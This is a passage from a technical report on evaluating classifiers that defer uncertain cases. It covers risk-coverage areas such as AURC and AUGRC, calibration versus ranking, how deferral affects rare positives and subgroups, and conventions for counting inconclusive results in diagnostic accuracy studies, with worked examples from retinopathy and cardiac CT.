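| Classifier | Ranks of its errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
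|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.188 | 0.058 |
| B | 12, 13, 15 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| C | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.108 | 0.085 |

Classifier C makes more errors than A and ranks them less well, but its AURC is over 40% lower. Almost all of A's AURC comes from its one top-ranked error. A's normalised AURC is 1.28, worse than a random ranking, even though A puts two-thirds of the pairs in the right order. AUGRC is equal for A and B and higher for C.

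For right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC follows directly from accuracy and failure AUROC. Pick one case at random, then use the confidence score of a second random case as the referral threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first case is an error and the classifier accepts it. With accuracy a, this can happen in two ways. Both cases are errors with probability (1 − a)², and the first has the higher score half the time. Alternatively, the first is an error and the second is correct, with probability a(1 − a), and the error outranks the correct label with probability 1 − AUROC. Adding the two gives

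AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − failure AUROC) + ½(1 − a)².

The running example has an accuracy of 94%. If its failure AUROC is 0.85, which its counts allow, then

AUGRC = 0.94 × 0.06 × 0.15 + ½ × 0.06² = 0.0085 + 0.0018 = 0.0103.

Averaged over all coverages, about 1% of incoming cases would get a wrong label that nobody reviews. This average would be 0.18% with a perfect ranking and 3% with a random one.

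The choice of area also matters for real classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a network trained with an option to abstain against one that averages its predictions over repeated runs with random parts switched off. The first was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but the second had the better AURC. Only four of the first network's 446 errors were among the 27% of images it was most confident about, yet those four had a large effect on its AURC. Many of the images that led to such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may be amplifying mistakes in the test data.

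In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. The rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data 500 times, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The two measures therefore often rank confidence scores differently, but the benchmark does not show which one a user should follow.

### What remains in favour of AURC

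Whether classifier A is better than C depends on coverage. At 50% coverage, A has an error rate of 10%, while B and C make no errors. At 80% coverage, A's error rate is 6.25%, compared with 18.75% for B and 25% for C. A is a poor choice for someone who intends to accept only the safest few cases, as its AURC indicates. AURC gives every coverage the same weight, but one error changes the error rate much more at low coverage than at high coverage.

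Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) had earlier defended AURC over AUROC in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*. They pointed out that each deferred case costs money, because a person or a larger model has to process it, and that the usual AUROC curve doesn't show coverage. They also considered AUROC unfair when the underlying classifiers differ, since each confidence score is then tested on a different set of errors. AUGRC avoids this unfairness because it includes accuracy.

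For a single classifier, however, AUGRC adds nothing to failure AUROC, because accuracy is fixed and the formula above then always ranks two confidence scores in the same order as failure AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, makes this point and therefore does not treat AUGRC as an independent check. In one of its comparisons, one confidence score had the better AUGRC and the other was better by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen operating point, although neither difference was conclusive.

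AURC is still widely used. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, extend it to test sets that include inputs unlike the training data, and count each such input as an error if the classifier accepts it. Other papers, such as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), report both areas.

### Estimating AURC from small samples

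The weight that AURC gives to confident errors also makes it hard to estimate. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that with unlimited data AURC equals the ordinary error rate with each error multiplied by −ln(q), where q is the share of cases with higher confidence. These weights average 1 but have no upper limit. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one with 1% of cases above it has 4.6, and one with 0.1% above it has 6.9.

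A finite sample does limit how large a weight can be. In a sample of n cases, the top-ranked case has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 3.6 for 20 cases, however extreme its confidence would be in the full population. Zhou and colleagues show that estimates from finite samples are generally biased but approach the true AURC as the sample grows. They also give a second set of weights, with a maximum of 3.0 for 20 cases, that always produces a lower estimate and approaches the same value. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the first set to language models.

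Chance variation is probably a bigger practical problem than bias. Very confident errors are rare, so a small test set may contain one or none, and a single one can make the AURC several times higher.

### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

Excess AURC measures the distance from a perfect ranking, but a large excess doesn't necessarily mean that the confidence score is poor. In the earlier example, 100 patients have an estimated lung-cancer risk of 0.3. If all of them get a negative label, 30 labels are wrong, and a perfect ranking would have to place exactly those 30 patients last. No confidence score can do this if the scans contain nothing that distinguishes those 30 patients from the other 70.

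Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the gap between the real and ideal curves at each coverage. In the running example, the ideal error rate at a coverage of 80% is zero, so the gap there is 2.75 percentage points. At full coverage it is zero, because ranking no longer matters. The area of the gap over all coverages is the excess AURC. They derive an upper limit on the gap that has five parts:

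- uncertainty in the true labels that no classifier could remove
- a model too simple to learn the best rule
- a confidence score that puts cases in the wrong order
- chance variation in a finite sample
- practical problems, such as incomplete training or a change in the population

Their experiments varied several of these five parts separately. The gap between the curves and the ideal was wider for images whose labels annotators disagreed about, and narrower for larger networks. It also widened when a cancer detector classified tissue images from a hospital system that had not supplied its training data. The five parts overlap, since a larger network can improve both the predicted labels and the ranking.

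### Ranking is not calibration

The areas above depend only on the order of the confidence scores. If a classifier with an error rate of 6% gave every case a confidence of 0.94, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for choosing which cases to defer. Halving a classifier's confidence scores would ruin their calibration but leave the risk-coverage curve unchanged, because the order would stay the same.

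Calibration matters when a developer derives the threshold from costs, because Chow's rule compares the probability of error with the cost of referral. It matters much less when the developer fixes the coverage or chooses the threshold using labeled calibration cases. *ShiftGuard* therefore reports calibration separately from ranking.

Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This cannot change the confidence ranking when there are two classes, but it can reorder some cases when there are more. Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Combining five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most. They advise against calibration methods that sort scores into a few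 bins, because all cases in a bin get the same score and can no longer be ranked against each other.

In a study of cervical screening, ranking and calibration moved in opposite directions. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two small networks to label images of single cells as normal or abnormal, then compared the better network with an ensemble that averages the probabilities from both. The dataset has 917 images, 675 of them abnormal, and they tested the networks on each fifth in turn.

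| Measure | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| AURC, average of five test sets | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Calibration error | 0.0247 | 0.0339 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| False alarms at full coverage | 21 | 11 |
| Misses at full coverage | 10 | 14 |

Calibration error here is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping cases with similar confidence. The ensemble halved AURC but was less well calibrated. Albzour and Lam suggest that averaging the networks' probabilities pulls them towards the middle, which harms calibration, but also removes confident errors that only one network makes.

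The AURC result is fairly fragile. Each test set has only about 183 images, so one error at the top of the ranking would add about 0.03 to its AURC, several times the values in the table. Even an error in the middle would add nearly 0.004, more than the difference between the two classifiers. The ensemble did have the lower AURC in all five test sets, which is better evidence than the average alone. The coverage before the first error is even more fragile, because it depends on a single image and comes from pooling five test sets whose confidence scores were calibrated separately.

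### Areas that ignore the type of error

The ensemble made fewer errors overall, but it missed 14 abnormal images instead of 10. A miss is usually the worse error in screening because the patient may get no follow-up, but AURC counts it the same as a false alarm. Albzour and Lam acknowledge this and call for a version of the curve based on the clinical consequences of errors.

Despite its extra misses, the ensemble could still be the better choice for a system with referral. The 14 misses occur when it must label every image. At 72.8% coverage it makes no errors, so all 14 are among the images it would defer, and a reviewer could still catch them. At a coverage close to 100%, the extra misses could matter more than the lower AURC.

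The accepted-case error rate in the running example would stay the same if all 220 errors were misses. The risk-coverage curve and every area under it would also stay the same, as long as the errors kept their ranks.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. If two systems' labels are right and wrong at the same ranks, both have made the same number of errors after any number of accepted cases, so their error rates are equal at every coverage and so are their AURCs. Their excess AURCs are equal too, because both make the same total number of errors. The proof extends to any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong labels, including failure AUROC and the standard form of AUGRC. All these measures are equal for the two systems however much the harm from their errors differs.

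A system can have a better (lower) AURC than another and still do more harm. Suppose systems S and T rank the same 20 cases in the same order and differ on only two of them. S is wrong on the case at rank 15, and T is wrong on the case at rank 5. S has the lower AURC because its error comes later. But if S's error is a miss with a harm weight of 100 and T's is a false alarm with a weight of 1, T does far less harm averaged over all coverages.

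Lei and colleagues show that the obvious fix, replacing each error in AURC with its cost, ignores the value of right answers. In their example, one answer has a 10% chance of being right and an error on it costs 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.09. Another has a 90% chance of being right and an error on it costs 1, so its expected cost is 0.10. Cost-weighted AURC gives a better score for accepting the first answer before the second, even though the first has a 90% chance of being wrong.

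Their alternative, UtilityAUC, gives credit for correct answers and subtracts penalties for wrong answers and unnecessary refusals. Its weights fall steadily with rank, as AUGRC's do. They tested it on 20 language models with 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline to answer. Three models with almost the same accuracy on the answerable half, about 61%, scored between 0.75 and 0.82. The models also differed in how often they declined the questions they should have declined, so error penalties alone don't explain the difference in scores. Language models estimated the penalties by comparing the consequences of different mistakes. On a sample of 1,500 questions, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking by 25 people.

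### Partial areas, cost curves and miss curves

The area under the full curve includes coverages that nobody would use. A partial area averages only over a plausible range, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverages are irrelevant. The choice of range can change which classifier ranks best. Classifier A has the worst AURC of the three over the full curve, but between coverages of 70% and 90% it has the lowest average accepted-case error rate, at 6.3%, compared with 17.5% for B and 25.2% for C. The evaluator should choose the range before seeing the curves, for the same reason that a developer should not choose a threshold on the test set.

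Partial areas still treat all errors alike. AUGRC can include costs, which is the purpose of the fifth requirement. With a cost of 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the errors among accepted cases in the running example cost

(20 × 100 + 200 × 1) / 10,000 = 0.22 per incoming case at 80% coverage

(120 × 100 + 480 × 1) / 10,000 = 1.25 per incoming case at full coverage.

The cost rises nearly sixfold over the last 2,000 cases, while the number of errors rises less than threefold. These figures include neither the cost of reviewing nor the reviewer's mistakes.

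*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) plots similar curves in which each case has its own cost. On all five datasets, cost-weighted error generally fell as the classifier deferred more. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, a classifier trained to give costly cases more weight had a higher cost-weighted error than an ordinary one at every coverage. The error at full coverage alone would not have shown that this difference persisted among the most confident predictions.

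When people can't agree on costs, an evaluator can plot the miss rate against coverage instead. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) does this for classes where misses are especially dangerous and also reports the area under the curve. It warns that the area can be misleading, because a deferral rule that does best at 50% to 70% coverage can have a lower area than another rule but still miss more at 80%.

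The choice of denominator also affects this curve, except at full coverage, where the miss rate in the running example is 120 / 500 = 24% either way. Dividing by accepted positives makes the curve mostly noise at low coverage, where the classifier may accept very few of them. If the evaluator divides by all positives instead, the curve never falls as coverage rises, but deferring positives still keeps it low.

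## Which positives and which errors end up deferred

The error rate at full coverage is the sum of an accepted part and a deferred part. Each part is a share of the cases multiplied by the error rate within that share. In the running example,

0.8 × 2.75% + 0.2 × 19% = 2.2% + 3.8% = 6%.

The accepted part of the sum is the generalised risk, and the deferred part comes from wrong forced predictions. The accuracy on the deferred orthopaedic notes in the first section came from rearranging this sum. That rearrangement is valid only if all the figures come from the same classifier and the same cases. Some methods do not meet this condition. SelectiveNet, for example, trains a separate network for each target coverage.

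The miss rate splits in the same way, with positives in place of all cases. The classifier accepts 64% of the positives and misses 6.25% of those. It defers the other 36%, and its forced predictions would miss 55.6% of them:

0.64 × 6.25% + 0.36 × 55.6% = 4% + 20% = 24%.

| Running example | Total | Deferred | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Negatives | 9,500 | 1,820 | 19% |
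| Positives | 500 | 180 | 36% |
| Correct labels | 9,400 | 1,620 | 17% |
| False alarms | 480 | 280 | 58% |
| Would-be misses | 120 | 100 | 83% |

Deferral takes a fifth of the cases, over a third of the positives and five-sixths of the would-be misses.

### Why deferral draws in rare positives

The deferred cases include errors by design. When positives are rare, they also include many positives that the classifier would label correctly, such as 80 of the 180 deferred positives in the running example.

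At a prevalence of 5%, the odds that a case is positive are 1 to 19 before any evidence. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are calibrated and it defers any case where neither label has a probability of at least 0.9. Flagging a case as positive requires odds of at least 9 to 1, so the evidence must be at least 171 times as likely in a positive case as in a negative one. Clearing a case requires odds of 1 to 9 or lower, which is possible even when the evidence is 2.1 times as likely in a positive case. Fairly strong evidence of a positive therefore leads to a referral, while no evidence at all leads to a confident negative label. If half of all cases were positive, these ratios would be 9 and 1/9, so both labels would require equally strong evidence.

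Pugnana and colleagues measured this effect with the minority coefficient, which is the rarer class's share of the accepted cases divided by its share of all cases. A value of 1 means deferral leaves the class balance unchanged. In the running example, the coefficient is 4% / 5% = 0.8.

They computed it for 18 methods on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. For 16 of the methods, the coefficient fell as coverage fell, and for 11 it was below 0.5 at 70% coverage. SelectiveNet had the lowest average, 0.375. Multiplying the coefficient by coverage gives the share of the rarer class that a classifier accepts. By this report's calculation, SelectiveNet therefore deferred about 74% of the rarer class while deferring only 30% of all cases.

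The two exceptions, whose coefficients stayed close to 1, both use the approach of Pugnana and Ruggieri, which sets cutoffs by the rank of a score rather than by its distance from 0.5. With an AUROC of 0.9 and a prevalence of 5%, the upper cutoff is at the 85.5th percentile of scores (0.9 × 0.95), before any adjustment to the target coverage. The classifier thus accepts the top 14.5% of cases, more than enough to include the 5% that are positive, but at least about two-thirds of those accepted cases must be negative. That may suit a lender who wants to rank applicants, but not someone who acts on every accepted label.

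A low minority coefficient can be acceptable. If missing a positive does serious harm and the reviewers are good, a hospital may want to send them a third of the positives. The same coefficient is more worrying if referral means a long delay, or if someone quotes the accepted-case sensitivity as though it covered all positives.

A developer who wants the classifier to perform equally well on rare and common classes does need a different rule. *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) studies the balanced error, which is the average of the classes' error rates. Among accepted cases in the running example, the balanced error is (6.25% + 2.6%) / 2 = 4.4%, while the plain error rate is 2.75%. The balanced error is harder to minimize because each error's weight depends on which other cases the classifier accepts. Each miss adds 1/320 to the positives'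 error rate in the example, but would add 1/200 if the classifier accepted only 200 positives.

Narasimhan and colleagues proved that the best rule reweights the probability of each class and compares the result with a threshold that varies from case to case. With two classes, this reduces to a separate fixed cutoff for each label. Training the classifier with extra weight on rare classes and then applying one confidence threshold produces a different rule. ImageNet-LT is a collection of photographs in which some classes have 20 or fewer training images. On this dataset, the usual single threshold left a much higher error rate on rare classes than on common ones, and the new rule narrowed that gap.

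### Scoring the referral rule

The referral rule can also be treated as a classifier for detecting wrong labels. In *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) proposed two measures of how well it does this.

Classification quality is the share of all cases that are either accepted with a correct label or deferred with a wrong one. In the running example it is

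(7,780 + 380) / 10,000 = 81.6%.

Without deferral, classification quality is the same as accuracy, which is 94% here. Deferral makes the system worse by this measure, because it sends 1,620 correct labels to a reviewer along with 380 wrong ones. This amounts to counting a referral as half as bad as an error. But since 2,000 referrals remove 380 errors, deferral is worthwhile in this example whenever a referral is less than 0.19 times as bad as an error. Where a review is far less bad than a missed positive, as is often the case in screening, classification quality is a poor guide to whether the classifier should defer.

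Rejection quality compares the ratio of wrong to correct labels among deferred cases with the same ratio among all cases:

(380 / 1,620) / (600 / 9,400) = 3.67.

The rule defers 63.3% of the wrong labels and 17.2% of the correct ones, a ratio of 3.67. Random deferral would give a ratio of about 1.

Rejection quality does not show how many errors remain among the accepted cases. In an illustration by Condessa and colleagues, a classifier also defers 20% of its cases with a rejection quality of 3.67, but it is wrong on 37.5% of the cases it accepts. If a rule deferred only one case, and that case was mislabeled, its rejection quality would be infinite, but 599 errors would remain in the running example. Condessa and colleagues show that the share of cases deferred, the accuracy on accepted cases and the classification quality are together enough to calculate how many right and wrong labels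 the classifier accepted and deferred.

Like AURC, none of these numbers separates misses from false alarms.

### Misses that stay in the accepted set

A confidence threshold can defer a missed positive only if the classifier has low confidence in its negative label. *Not Just How Much, But Where* measures the misses that remain among accepted cases in a study of retinal photographs. It treats the two most serious of four grades of diabetic eye damage as critical, and defines the critical false-negative rate as the share of accepted critical cases that the network labels as safe. With 80% of cases accepted, this rate was 43.9% when the confidence score was the highest class probability, and 30.2% when the score measured uncertainty about the critical grades specifically.

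To compute that score, the researchers ran the network 30 times on each photograph with slightly different parameters. For each critical grade, they divided the variance of its probability across the runs by twice the average probability, then used the larger result. The division matters because a rare grade usually gets a low probability, and a probability that averages 6% cannot vary much. Variance alone therefore makes the network seem sure about rare grades even when the runs disagree. With another common way of generating the runs, a different score performed best instead.

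Deferral can leave a set of accepted cases that is harder to classify than the full set. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested classifiers that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records, chest X-rays or both. The main model that used both had an AUROC of 0.739 when it labeled every patient. Its AUROC among accepted patients, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.705.

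They attribute the decline to poor calibration on patients with the less common conditions. The model's average calibration error was about 2 percentage points over all patients but 49 points among those with the condition in question. Some of that difference is unavoidable. If 5% of patients have a condition and a classifier gives everyone a 5% risk, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet it is 95% confident in the wrong label for every patient who has it.

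Across conditions, deferral tended to help least, or to do harm, where the calibration error among affected patients was largest. A condition's rarity could contribute to both the calibration error and the poor deferral results, so this does not prove that calibration is the cause. Giving rare conditions more weight in training reduced the calibration error but seldom led to a statistically significant improvement in deferral. Detectors of malicious instructions to chatbots can also miss positives with high confidence, as described in a later section.

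### Groups that gain less from deferral

The same problem can affect groups of people or images within a class. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied groups defined by the true label together with a feature that often accompanies it. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, and an X-ray classifier may learn to recognize the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who need the classifier most because doctors may not have diagnosed or treated them yet.

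On five datasets of images and text, overall accuracy among accepted cases rose as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or became less accurate. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, reducing coverage to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair color in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell.

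Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence score, made positive if the classifier's label is right and negative if it is wrong. A referral threshold removes the cases with margins close to zero. This helps a group whose margins are mostly positive, but in a group whose margins are mostly negative, confident errors make up a larger share of the cases that remain.

Suppose, as an invented example, that margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is −0.5 for a group making up 10% of cases and 1.5 for everyone else. A referral threshold of 1 then gives the following results.

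| | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy among accepted cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 31% | 18% | 38% |
| Everyone else | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| All cases | 87% | 95% | 67% |

Overall accuracy improves by almost eight percentage points, while accuracy in the small group falls by 13 points. That group makes up about 6% of the accepted cases but 85% of the errors among them.

Jones and colleagues proved that raising the referral threshold steadily improves accuracy in a group that starts above 50% accuracy and steadily reduces it in a group that starts below. This result holds for symmetric margin distributions of a broad type that includes the normal distribution. A group that starts above 50% can still fall further behind other groups. To test for this, they compared each classifier with a reference that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong labels but picks them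 at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group.

To remedy this, they trained the classifier to minimize its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. This made accuracy more equal across groups at full coverage, and deferral then improved accuracy for every group. But the method requires group labels in the training data, which developers often lack.

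Groups can also differ in how often the classifier accepts them. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured the coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least accepted group. If we treat positives as that group, the gap in the running example is 80% − 64% = 16 percentage points. Sahoo and colleagues tested three models that classify a photograph by comparing it with text descriptions. One dataset was Waterbirds, which shows land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds.

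They set one threshold for all images, aiming for 80% coverage, and first measured confidence as the difference between the scores of the two most likely classes. The coverage gap was 13 to 22 points, partly because the score difference grows when the background matches the bird. Using the top class's score alone reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the error rate among accepted cases by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

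Adding random noise to a confidence score would also even out coverage while causing more errors, so Sahoo and colleagues used noise as a baseline. On Waterbirds, the top score offered a better trade-off than noise for all three models. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 categories in six kinds of setting, the score was worse than noise for one model and about equal for the other two, and it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. A score that is fairer on one dataset may therefore be a bad choice on another.

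Small groups face a further disadvantage, because classifiers tend to be less certain about people who are rare in their training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can therefore amplify existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes deciding cases from small subgroups by consistency with the larger subgroups that contain them, so that the classifier defers only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could deliberately abuse deferral by citing uncertainty as a reason to defer people it would rather not serve.

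### Deferral in screening for diabetic retinopathy

Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, reports enough detail to show how the positives in a real dataset were split between accepted and deferred cases. The task is to decide from a photograph of the retina whether a patient has diabetic eye damage that needs further examination. Mardhani trained several small classifiers on the output of RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal images. The referral rule deferred roughly the most uncertain 20% of images.

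The table covers a classifier trained and evaluated on the APTOS dataset, another trained and evaluated on the larger DDR dataset, and the APTOS classifier applied to DDR without retraining. In all three cases, images were deferred based on entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The rows marked "derived" are calculated here from the counts and rates in Mardhani's tables.

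| | APTOS | DDR | APTOS classifier on DDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 366 | 1,878 | 1,878 |
| Positives (derived) | 154 | 844 | 844 |
| Deferred images (derived for DDR) | 73 | 375 | 375 |
| Deferred positives (derived) | 25 | 148 | 182 |
| Misses at full coverage | 3 | 129 | 616 |
| Misses among accepted images | 0 | 72 | 519 |
| Would-be misses deferred (derived) | 3 | 57 | 97 |
| Expected with random deferral (derived) | 0.6 | 26 | 123 |
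| Accepted-case sensitivity | 100% | 90% | 22% |
| Share of all positives flagged automatically (derived) | 84% | 74% | 17% |

On APTOS, deferral left no misses among the accepted images, but there were only three misses to begin with. With no misses among 129 accepted positives, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still about 2.3%. Mardhani also probably used these validation images to choose the version of the classifier with the highest sensitivity, so new images might well produce a few misses.

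On DDR, a harder test, deferral sent the reviewer 57 of the 129 positives that the classifier would have missed, about twice as many as random deferral would have sent. Sensitivity among accepted images rose from 85% to 90%. But the share of all positives that the classifier flagged without help fell from 85% to 74%, because deferral also sent the reviewer 91 positives that the classifier would have flagged. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar figure, called automatic recall, for wildlife photographs.

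On DDR, the classifier deferred 17.5% of the positives, slightly less than the 20% it deferred of all images. This fits the earlier explanation, because positives are not rare in this dataset. They make up 45% of the images, and the minority coefficient is about 1.03.

Mardhani also found that a lower decision threshold could remove misses without deferral, but with many more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.03, a standard classifier missed no positives on DDR but raised 928 false alarms among 1,034 negatives. The classifier in the DDR column raised 979. On APTOS, a threshold of 0.20 removed all three misses and increased false alarms from 30 to 67.

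Those DDR thresholds are extreme, and a more moderate one gives a fairer comparison. Suppose the original decision threshold was 0.5 and the classifier deferred the images with probabilities closest to it. Lowering the threshold to the bottom of the deferred range would then give the same 72 misses as deferral, with 421 false alarms instead of 307 (derived). The classifier would flag 1,193 images, which equals the 818 it flags plus the 375 it defers when deferral is used. If every flagged patient sees a specialist, the same number of patients need human attention with or without deferral. Deferral saves work only if reviewing a deferred image takes less effort than the examination that follows a flag.

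On DDR, the APTOS classifier detected only 27% of the positives and missed 616. Deferral by entropy caught 97 of those misses, fewer than the 123 that random deferral would have caught on average. It deferred 37% of the positives that the classifier had detected but only 16% of those it had missed (derived), so sensitivity among accepted images fell from 27% to 22%. Jones and colleagues describe this pattern for a group with an accuracy below 50%; here the group is all the positives.

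The accepted-case error rate improved slightly, from 40.1% to 38.5% (derived), because deferral removed 78 of the 137 false alarms, so it would not have revealed the problem. Rejection quality was 1.31 (derived), which also suggests that the rule was better than chance. Mardhani tried a second signal based on the variance of the classifier's output. It deferred 138 positives that the classifier would have missed, but only four false alarms. Its rejection quality was 0.91 (derived), worse than chance, yet it left 41 fewer misses among the accepted images than entropy did.

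## Counting deferred cases in sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity are defined for tests with two possible results, but a classifier that defers has three. Medical researchers faced this problem long before machine learning, because some blood test results fall in a borderline range and some scans come out blurred. They call such results inconclusive and have several conventions for counting them, which can give very different values of sensitivity and specificity for the same test.

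### The 3×2 table and four ways to reduce it

Diagnostic studies usually report a 2×2 table, with the test result in the rows and the truth in the columns. A 3×2 table adds a row for inconclusive results. In the running example, that row holds the deferred cases.

| Result | Positive cases | Negative cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 300 | 200 | 28.5 |
| Defer | 180 | 1,820 | 1.9 |
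| Clear | 20 | 7,480 | 0.05 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | |

The likelihood ratio of a result is the share of positives that get that result divided by the share of negatives that get it. For a deferral, it is 36% / 19.2% = 1.9. Multiplying the odds of being positive before the test by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

To get a single sensitivity and specificity from this table, an analyst has to decide what to do with the middle row.

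| Convention | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude deferred cases | 300 / 320 = 93.75% | 7,480 / 7,680 = 97.4% |
| Count them as positive | (300 + 180) / 500 = 96% | 7,480 / 9,500 = 78.7% |
| Count them as negative | 300 / 500 = 60% | (7,480 + 1,820) / 9,500 = 97.9% |
| Intention to diagnose | 300 / 500 = 60% | 7,480 / 9,500 = 78.7% |

The intention-to-diagnose approach counts every deferral as an error, so a deferred positive becomes a false negative and a deferred negative becomes a false positive. Sensitivity is then the accepted-case sensitivity multiplied by the share of positives that the classifier accepts, here 93.75% × 64% = 60%. This is the same quantity as the share of positives flagged automatically in the retinopathy data above.

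Exclusion is the only one of the four that an evaluator can compute without knowing the true labels of the deferred cases. That probably helps to explain its popularity. (The next section deals with true labels that are missing.)

Some papers state the intention-to-diagnose rule backwards. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) describes it as counting diseased patients as false positives and healthy ones as false negatives. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) each reverse the rule once and then state it correctly. The reversed version can't be right, since a false positive is by definition a case without the disease. A program that followed it would compute a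 sensitivity of 300 / 2,140 = 14% for the running example.

A subtler mistake is to take the sensitivity from one convention and the specificity from another. Landsheer applied a common method for setting two cutoffs to a blood test for carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease. The lower cutoff leaves 5% of carriers below it, and the upper one leaves 5% of non-carriers above it, so the test seems to have a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. But the first figure counts the women between the cutoffs as positive and the second counts them as negative. They made up 53% of all the women, including 31% of the carriers and 65% of the non-carriers. Among women who did get a result,

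sensitivity = 1 − 5 / 69 = 93%

specificity = 1 − 5 / 35 = 86%.

The same mixture in the running example would give 96% and 97.9%, as though every deferral had ended in a correct label.

### Coronary CT angiography

The best-known measurement of how much the counting convention matters comes from coronary CT angiography, a scan used to find narrowed heart arteries. Calcium in the artery walls can make parts of the scan unreadable. Schütz's 2013 dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, builds on a 2012 paper with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. It reports a search that found 120 eligible studies with 10,287 patients, all of whom had also had conventional angiography as the reference standard. According to Landsheer, 109 of the studies had unreadable results, but only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to fill in both a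 2×2 and a 3×2 table.

In those 26 studies, the pooled sensitivity was 98.2% (95% confidence interval 96.7% to 99.1%) with the unreadable scans left out and 92.7% (88.5% to 95.3%) under intention to diagnose. The intervals do not overlap. Ma and colleagues later analyzed the same studies under all four conventions, with a slightly different statistical model.

| Convention | Sensitivity | Specificity |
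|---|---|---|
| Exclude unreadable scans | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count them as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count them as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Intention to diagnose | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Dividing the last row by the first suggests that about 6% of the diseased patients and 13% of the healthy ones had unreadable scans. The gap between conventions therefore depends mostly on how often scans are unreadable, and scanners have improved. Menke and Kowalski (2016) pooled 30 studies and found that scanners with at least 64 detector rows gave unreadable results for about 2.5% of diseased patients and 7.5% of healthy ones. At those rates, the choice of convention could change sensitivity by only two or three percentage points.

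Schütz also reports that the likelihood ratio of a negative result rose from 0.02 to 0.09 under intention to diagnose. A normal scan would divide a patient's odds of disease by 50 at the first ratio, but only by about 11 at the second. The second ratio does not apply to a patient with a readable, normal scan, because the results counted as negative include diseased patients whose scans were unreadable.

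This can be misleading. In the running example, intention to diagnose gives 200 false negatives and 7,480 true negatives, so 2.6% of the supposed negatives are positive. Among the cases the classifier clears, only 0.27% are positive. A clinician could not identify the larger group, because a deferred case belongs to it only if it turns out to be positive. Intention to diagnose can give a usable sensitivity and specificity, but the chance that a particular label is right should be calculated from the accepted cases alone.

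### Uninterpretable and intermediate results

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, argue that the right way to handle an inconclusive result depends on why it is inconclusive. An uninterpretable result is invalid because the test failed, as with a contaminated urine culture or a badly taken smear, and repeating the test may give a usable result. An intermediate result comes from a test that worked, so it is valid, but its value lies between clearly positive and clearly negative. Repeating that test should give much the same value.

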